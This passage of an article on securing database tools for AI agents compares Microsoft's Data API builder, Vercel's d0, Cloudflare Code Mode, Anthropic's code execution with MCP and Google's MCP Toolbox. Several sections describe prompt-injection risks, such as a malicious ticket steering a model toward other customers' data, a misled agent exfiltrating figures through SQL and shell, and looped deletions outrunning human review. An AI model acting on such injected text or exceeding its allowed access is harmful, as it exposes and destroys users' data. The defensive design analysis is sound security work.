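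Nixon recommends the last of these for quick trials, where it is convenient, but trial configurations sometimes end up in production. The launch post's example gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers. With the default authentication in version 2.0, anyone who could reach that server could delete customers one by one, even with seven well-defined tools, provided the server's database account had the right to do so.

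Developers can avoid such mistakes by using one command to list the tables that a pattern would expose before applying it, and another to see what each role can actually do.

Version 2.0 also added a stronger protection, in which the server connects to the database as the person using the agent instead of through a shared account. The database can then apply its own rules on which rows that person may see, which solves much of the confused deputy problem. In a Microsoft demonstration from July 2026, an application queries the database for the identity of the connected user and gets back the user's own email address. The protection works only with Microsoft's SQL databases and login system, and the developer has to turn off caching.

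Per-user identity is probably the product's most valuable security feature. It doesn't depend on primitives, because the database would enforce the same rules if the model wrote its own SQL.

For oversight, the server can record every tool call in the same monitoring system as the company's other API traffic. Microsoft doesn't report whether anyone finds errors in these records.

### Vercel's d0

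Vercel took the opposite approach in December 2025 and removed most of the tools from its internal agent, d0. The agent answers employees' questions in Slack by writing SQL queries for the company's analytics data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how the developers had first given the model tools for finding tables, planning joins, checking syntax and recovering from errors. They spent more time maintaining these tools than improving the agent, and each new model required further adjustments.

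The published code for the old agent lists 17 tools. The new agent has only `ExecuteCommand`, which runs shell commands, and `ExecuteSQL`, which runs queries. To find out how two tables join, the model searches a folder of files that define the company's measures, dimensions and joins, instead of calling a tool such as `JoinPathFinder`.

Vercel compared the two versions:

| | Old agent | New agent |
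|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The rise from 80% to 100% is a difference of one query out of five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of such tests, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Even an agent with a true success rate of 55% would do so about one time in twenty.

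The difference in speed is more convincing because it remains when the old agent's failed query is left out. That query took 724 seconds, more than half of the old agent's total time, but the other four averaged about 162 seconds with the old agent and 61 with the new one. The step counts are less reliable. Vercel reports that the old agent averaged 12 steps over five queries, but also that the failed query took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average to at least 20. The average of 12 must leave out that query or be wrong.

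The old agent could already run SQL, so Vercel's comparison does not show that free queries work better than primitives. Many of the tools that Vercel deleted, such as `GenerateAnalysisPlan` and `FinalizeQueryPlan`, were stages in a fixed procedure, not operations on data. The comparison is better evidence that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions, may not need help planning a query. Vercel also removed much of the prompt, so removing the tools may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

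Vercel stresses that the new design worked because the files were well organised and clearly written. It warns that a company with poor documentation would "just get faster bad queries". Vercel also has a commercial interest, since the new agent uses its sandbox, model gateway and development kit. In Goyal's later test, an agent with SQL did better than one with only a shell.

The new agent can "execute arbitrary bash commands", but only in a sandbox that contains copies of the documentation, not the analytics data, so a command that deleted every file there would do little harm. The agent can reach the data only through `ExecuteSQL`, and what it can do to the data depends on the database account's permissions, which Vercel doesn't describe. A read-only account would be enough for an agent that only answers questions, and would probably not have changed any of the results.

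Combining the two tools creates another risk. If the sandbox can reach the internet, a misled model could read confidential figures with one tool and send them out with the other. The published code creates the sandbox without any network settings, so anyone copying it should check what network access the default allows.

### Code that can call only approved operations

Some companies let the model write programs but restrict what the programs can access. Cloudflare's Code Mode converts each tool's schema into a TypeScript function. The model writes a program that calls these functions, an isolated environment runs it, and only what the program prints or returns goes back to the model. Cloudflare argues that models write TypeScript well because their training data contains a lot of it, but few tool calls.

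Anthropic described a similar method, code execution with MCP, in November 2025. The method presents the available tools as files in folders, so the model can open only the definitions it needs. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies a meeting transcript into a customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the model must read the whole transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent uses code instead, the program passes the transcript from one function to the other.

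The same approach would solve the Ohio problem without a view or any SQL. Suppose `all_rows` is a helper function that calls Microsoft's `read_records` until it reaches the last page:

```python
ohio = {c["id"] for c in all_rows("Customers", "state eq 'OH'")}
total = sum(o["amount"]
            for o in all_rows("Orders", "year eq 2026")
            if o["customerId"] in ohio)
print(total)
```

The program may fetch many rows, which is less efficient than a join in the database, but the model receives only the total. The Wikidata agents that called 13 functions from Python also benefited from this arrangement, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from the vendors.

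Security depends mainly on the boundary around the functions, where the server can still check and refuse each call. Anthropic suggests that software could also replace names and email addresses with placeholders before output reaches the model. The program could then copy a thousand customers' details from one system to another without the model seeing them.

But restricting a program to approved operations achieves little if the company approves everything. Cloudflare's two tools reach the company's whole programming interface, so what a program can do depends on the user's permissions. Programs also make it easier to repeat a mistake. An agent that deletes records through ordinary tool calls requests each deletion separately, so a person can stop it after the first. A loop can delete 500 records before anyone reads the output, so the system needs to require approval when the program calls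 the delete function, as well as when the model submits the program.

Code Mode and Anthropic's method, unlike CaMeL, let the model read the output of one program before writing the next. This makes the agent more capable, but malicious text in that output can influence it.

### Google's parameterised queries

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases is an open-source server for developers who want to write the queries themselves. The developer puts each query in a configuration file, with blanks for the values that can change. A simplified tool for customer support might look like this:

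```yaml
get_open_tickets:
  kind: postgres-sql
  source: support-db
  description: Return the signed-in customer's open tickets
  parameters:
    - name: email
      type: string
      description: The customer's email address
      authServices:
        - name: company-login
          field: email
  statement: >
    SELECT id, subject FROM tickets
    WHERE customer_email = $1 AND status = 'open'
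```

This is an ordinary parameterised query, except for the lines under `authServices`, which make the server take the address from the customer's login instead of from the model. If a malicious ticket leads the model to try to request someone else's tickets, the model has no way to supply that person's address. This fixes the flaw in `get_ticket(ticketId)`, which let an agent request any customer's ticket by number.

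Such a tool is narrow in power and in authority, but it answers only one question. A company that wants broad coverage has to write many of them, and may have the problems that large sets of similar tools cause. The Toolbox also comes with ready-made tools for developers, including an `execute_sql` tool that accepts any query. Using the Toolbox therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow interface, so a security reviewer has to check the configuration file.

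### What public MCP servers can reach

Most companies and hobbyists who publish MCP servers have far less experience with database security than Microsoft or Google. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) reports an automated code analysis of 2,562 MCP applications of many kinds. Of these, 1,438 contained network functions and 1,237 contained functions that use operating system resources. File access was less common. Less popular servers often contained a disproportionate number of risky operations.

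These counts include access that servers need, so they don't measure how many servers have too much. A weather server has to use the network, for example, and a file management server has to open files. Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring excess access by comparing the code of database servers with the access their instructions called for.

The broader analysis does point to a limit of typed tools. A tool's schema restricts what the model can request, but the server behind it is an ordinary program that can usually do anything the account running it can. A server that offers a single, seemingly harmless lookup tool might also be able to read the user's files and connect to the internet. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in the server's code, or if its developer is malicious, the small set of tools offers no protection.

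Operators therefore need to restrict the server as well as the agent, for example by running the server in a container with few privileges and letting it connect only to its own database. In October 2026, Microsoft's Data API builder 2.1.5 added a version of its container that runs without administrator rights.
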